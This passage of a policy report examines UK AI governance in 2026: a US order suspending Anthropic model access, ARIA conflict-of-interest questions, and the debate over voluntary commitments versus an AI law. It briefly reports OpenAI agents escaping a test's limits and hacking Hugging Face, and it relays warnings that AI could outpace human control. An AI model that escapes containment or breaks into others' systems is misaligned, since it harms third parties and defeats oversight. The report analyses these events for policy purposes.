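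American officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen evidence of only a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The controls lasted 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the government relaxed them on 30 June and that Anthropic restored access worldwide.

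A week later, on 7 July, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026), its report on how Britain uses science in foreign policy. According to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, the Committee's members used the Anthropic order to attack the government's idea of sovereignty as "leverage". Under this idea, Britain needn't own every layer of a technology if it controls something other countries need. The MPs doubted that this would be enough when even an ally could cut off access.

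The MPs also rejected national security as the government's reason for not publishing a list of sovereign capabilities. In a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*, they wrote that secrecy was "unlikely to be hiding anything from competitors such as Russia and China" but left British companies uninformed. They wanted ministers to define technology sovereignty and say how far Britain would rely on its own capability and how far on trusted partners. Oxford researchers had given MPs a similar warning about access to advanced AI the day before, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

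On 8 July Onwurah asked Kendall whether she was worried about the lack of British investment in data centres, and how she would address the "effective monopoly position" of American cloud companies (Q104). Kendall replied that no country could control the whole AI supply chain, which runs from metals to chips, data centres and models. She admitted that Britain did not have enough control or leverage, but said the government was building more where the country was strong. She cited the £500 million sovereign AI fund and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, which would back British chip companies. Officials were also looking at how to shift government cloud spending towards British firms.

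Onwurah was pleased that Kendall had at last named some priorities: new foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most AI products), chips and British data centres. Presenting the report to the Commons the next day, she said the government needed "more clarity like that". In the same speech, recorded by Beyond the Vote, she called the American order "a watershed moment" and said it proved that "there is actually a kill switch".

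Onwurah was right that the US government can shut off British access to an American model within hours, and that it had done so. But she didn't mention that access had returned nine days before she spoke. The order wasn't aimed at Britain, American customers lost the models too, and Anthropic's older models kept working. A US order withdrawing cloud services would be more serious, because far more of the public sector's daily work depends on them.

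Kendall is also right that Britain can't build everything itself, and the Committee didn't ask it to, but her case is weak on scale and timing. The fund and the hardware plan total £1.6 billion, about 8% of the public sector's annual technology spending. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May. A British chip company that gets public money now will probably take years to make anything the US government would miss, and the June order made no exception for allies. Anthropic had worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but that didn't protect British users either.

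Government purchasing could make a difference sooner, because the money is already available. The Committee recommended using these purchases to give young British companies early income and a first major customer. Onwurah told MPs that nothing was as valuable to a company as a signed contract with the government, which was generally known to pay on time.

### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Onwurah's latest questions about dependence on large AI companies concern Clifford, who wrote the Plan. In her letter to Narayan of 4 September 2026, which also covered AI safety, she objected to his plan to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) while working for Anthropic. She called his new post "a global lobbying role" and said that holding both posts created "a clear conflict of interest".

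ARIA has a budget of £1.2 billion over four years, and Onwurah noted that much of the research it funds involves AI. ARIA is also part of the government's plan for sovereignty. In his April letter, Narayan had cited an ARIA project on AI hardware as one way Britain was building its own capability. An American AI company could benefit from knowing early which British ideas look promising, even if Clifford never intended to pass anything on. He took the job after writing the Plan, so the concern is about ARIA's present decisions, not his 50 recommendations in it.

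Onwurah asked Narayan what assessment the government had made before it let Clifford remain ARIA's chair, how it was protecting ARIA's independence, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Her last question was whether the government would ever consider a conflict of interest too serious for recusal and require a change of role. Recusal, the usual remedy, keeps a person out of the decisions affected by the conflict. That works if conflicts are occasional, but ARIA's chair might have to step aside often if much of its research involves AI. Onwurah asked for an answer by 18 September.

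## Has the government put growth ahead of safety?

Labour largely put growth ahead of safety in its first two years in office. Kendall told Onwurah in December 2025 that growth was her "No. 1 priority", and ministers presented AI safety mainly as a way to get more people to trust and use AI. They did not introduce the AI law that Labour had promised in 2024. Onwurah asked about that law in 2025 and was openly calling for legislation by September 2026. Burnham has since made AI safety a priority for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, but at the start of December 2026 he still had no AI bill and was relying on companies to cooperate.

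### How Britain oversees AI

Britain has no general AI law. Existing regulators police AI in their own fields, so Ofcom deals with online platforms and the Information Commissioner's Office with personal data. Ministers call this regulation "at the point of use". In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that point-of-use regulation was right for the "vast majority" of AI systems. Under this approach, an organisation that uses a biased AI tool is responsible for any resulting discrimination. Narayan confirmed to a parliamentary committee that this includes government departments, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

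The companies that build the models are held less accountable. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated AI regulation. It also thought developers had far too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the organisations using their models, since those organisations are often less able to spot a risk or prevent harm.

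For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, the government relies on voluntary commitments from developers and on the AI Security Institute, which works with the companies to test models for serious risks. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour renamed it in 2025. That December, Narayan told MPs it had tested over 30 frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025).

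Ministers have justified even this work by its benefits for growth. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the modelling of frontier risks was adequate, Narayan said the institute worked with national security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". Kendall had used the same reasoning about AI assurance, the business of independently checking that an organisation's AI is safe and fair. At the December 2025 hearing, Committee member Allison Gardner asked her whether a stronger assurance market would increase public trust (Q80). Kendall said it would help adoption, and that the countries that adopt a technology most widely benefit most from it. Mian added that good governance gives a company's staff and customers more confidence in its AI.

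People probably do avoid tools they don't trust. But measures that encourage adoption won't necessarily deal with the most serious risks, because a model can be reliable and popular with businesses and still be very useful to a hacker.

### "That sounds like a no"

After Gardner's question, Onwurah asked, "Will we have an AI Bill before we have the assurance, yes or no?" (Q81 in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript). Kendall said she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act, such as protecting children online, "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill". Onwurah replied, "That sounds like a no," and moved on because the session had already overrun. In her closing remarks, she told Kendall that the Committee would want a letter about the future legislative programme.

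Onwurah's reading was fair. But Kendall had rejected something the government never promised, since ministers had only said they would consult on a law for the most powerful models. A preference for targeted measures doesn't explain why the government had none for frontier AI.

Open Rights Group's *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026), a petition from a digital rights campaign, explains this more bluntly, saying that Starmer gave in to pressure from large technology companies. That is a campaigner's view of his motives, whereas Kendall's stated reasons were about how best to make law.

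The targeted measures ministers did take mostly dealt with harmful content. A week after the hearing, Narayan told MPs about a new offence covering AI models optimised for child sexual abuse. In May 2026, an MP cited warnings that advanced AI could threaten human existence and asked for enforceable international standards instead of non-binding agreements. Narayan pointed to existing rules on the use of AI, new powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make chatbots follow the law on illegal content, and the AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). He had just given a similar list in the same session, with the assurance industry in place of the chatbot powers, according to Westminster Brief. None of these measures requires a company to let outsiders test a frontier model before releasing it.

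Kendall made a better case against a large bill in July 2026, when Emily Darlington, a Labour member of the Committee, asked how legislation could keep up with technology (Q39). Kendall said that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years from the first idea and still wasn't fully in force, and that AI chatbots were barely around when the debate on it began. But she also worried that technology would get round any list of specific rules, which is a weakness of the approach she had preferred in December. George Freeman suggested broad principles instead, with prison for directors who break the law, and Kendall replied that she was always open to ideas.

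### Do voluntary commitments work?

The July hearing also produced two examples of voluntary commitments failing, neither of them about frontier AI.

Kendall had told social media platforms that she expected them to follow Ofcom's voluntary guidance on violence against women and girls, and that she was prepared to go further if they didn't. When Tom Collins, another member of the Committee, asked whether the platforms were failing to follow it (Q58), she agreed that they clearly were. She had already decided to ban under-16s from social media because, in her words, the companies "had their chance to make it safe and they failed".

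Onwurah took her example from telecoms, her own field. Phone companies have been switching off the old landline network, which some people's emergency alarms depended on. She told Mian that vulnerable people had died because the government left the switch-off to the market, and cited a coroner's report (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee transcript, Q98). When Mian said there had been no charter with the companies at the time, she pointed out that there had been voluntary agreements (Q99). He admitted these were not "crunchy enough", meaning they lacked the detail needed to make companies take the right steps. He had agreed a more detailed charter for the coming 2G mobile switch-off three years ahead, but Onwurah still feared the government was repeating its mistakes.

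She was about to ask much the same thing about AI.

### The Hugging Face hack and the call for a law

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Onwurah wrote to Narayan about it on 4 September, in the same letter in which she questioned Clifford's two jobs.

She asked what the incident meant for Britain's approach to AI safety, what requirements existed to report such incidents, and whether Narayan thought them adequate. She also asked what the government had discussed with frontier developers about stopping AI systems from getting round their safety controls, and how confident it was that developers tested their models rigorously enough before release. In the letter, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published, she asked too whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient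 or whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements". It is unclear whether Narayan met her deadline of 18 September.

These were the right questions, because the incident exposed a gap in the point-of-use approach. OpenAI was still testing the agents. No hospital, bank or government department was using them yet, so sector regulators had nothing to oversee. The law against hacking may apply afterwards, but it doesn't require a developer to contain its agents properly or to tell the British government when they get out.

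A week later, Onwurah went further in a PoliticsHome article of 11 September, *We must legislate to ensure the AI revolution delivers for us all* (2026). After what she called "a summer of tech shambles", she asked how technology was working "For Us", borrowing the slogan with which Burnham had won his seat in Makerfield. This was a change from her enthusiasm for the Plan in June 2025. She still believed an AI revolution could benefit everyone, as the headline shows, but she now thought it would take a law.

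Other parliamentarians supported her three days later, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. Its members were mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, so their bill would be much broader than one aimed at frontier developers. The government's response was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners complained to Burnham in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

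### What Burnham has offered

Ministers had begun to sound more worried about AI before Burnham took office. In early July Yvette Cooper, the Foreign Secretary, said that AI could be the security threat of the decade and that governments should not wait for an "AI Hiroshima" before agreeing global rules (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). In September Narayan urged countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). But in October *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

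Burnham gave his fullest answer on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. Liam Byrne, whose committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier, asked him about AI systems advancing faster than people could make them safe. Burnham quoted a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. Its experts said AI companies were using AI to build their next models. They believed, though "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof the methods would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times (2026), *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

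He proposed four "guardrails", and three of them match what Onwurah had asked about in September:

- People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.

The fourth is that AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants G20 countries to agree all this in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He set out his position in a press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), and sent the Liaison Committee a two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

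The press release gives no sign of a change on Onwurah's last question, whether voluntary commitments are enough. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with independent testing, but he announced no law that would require either. Byrne asked whether the companies would follow these principles, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people at the leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but a company can want governments to intervene and still withhold information about its own work.

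The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would bring data centres under the rules. This should help Britain cope with attacks that use AI. Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined, and he suspected that AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. But the duties he described fall on organisations that might be attacked, and don't appear to cover an AI company whose own agents break into someone else's systems.

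He also pointed to new money in the Budget, which provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Only part of the combined £700 million is for testing AI models, and the total is about a third of what the government plans to spend on public computing power. The comparison suggests that Burnham has changed his language more than his budget, but it doesn't prove that ministers care less about safety, because supercomputers cost more than safety tests.

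Four days after his appearance, Onwurah called for urgent regulation in response to warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption, according to PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026). Encryption protects online banking, medical records and private messages by scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Parliament could require developers to check whether a model can break widely used codes before they release it, and to warn the government privately if it can. A law can't repair a broken code, but early warning would give banks and hospitals some time to switch to stronger ones.

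### Would an AI law deter investment?

In arguing for a law, Onwurah assumes that it would help Britain benefit from AI. The usual objection is that early rules drive investment elsewhere. The Trump administration takes this view of its own industry. It is wary of any measure that could let Chinese companies gain on American ones, and Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Hours later, Burnham told the same meeting that he wanted a single set of global standards, Hits Radio reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

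Britain's experience gives the objection some support. Kendall told the Committee in December 2025 that British technology had attracted more venture capital that year than France, Germany and Switzerland combined (Q11). Unlike France and Germany, Britain isn't subject to the European Union's AI Act. But neither is Switzerland, and Britain was ahead of its neighbours in venture capital long before the Act existed. OpenAI partly blamed regulation for its pause of Stargate UK, but Britain had no AI law at the time, so leaving the bill unwritten was not enough to keep the project going.

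The evidence on the other side is also thin. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argued that its proposals need not compromise growth where AI can be used safely, but its summary gives no estimate of their cost. Kendall came close to Onwurah's position in July, when she told MPs that "to seize the opportunities of the future" the government had to deal with the real risks of AI (Q62). If she is right, safety rules could offset their cost by making people more willing to use AI, but nobody has shown how large that effect would be.

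Delay also causes problems for companies, which have known since 2024 that an AI law might be coming but can't plan for rules that no one has written.

Much depends on the kind of law Parliament passes. A broad law that banned some uses and created a new regulator would affect thousands of businesses that use AI, and some might well spend less on it. A narrow one could require the developers of frontier models to accept independent tests and report serious incidents. Only a handful of companies, most of them American, would have to comply, and few British start-ups would be affected. The worst risk is probably that one of those companies would delay releasing a model in Britain or withhold it. Burnham's preference for an international agreement therefore makes sense, because a company can't easily avoid rules that apply in all its main markets. But he needs the US government to agree, and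 Trump has already said he will resist.
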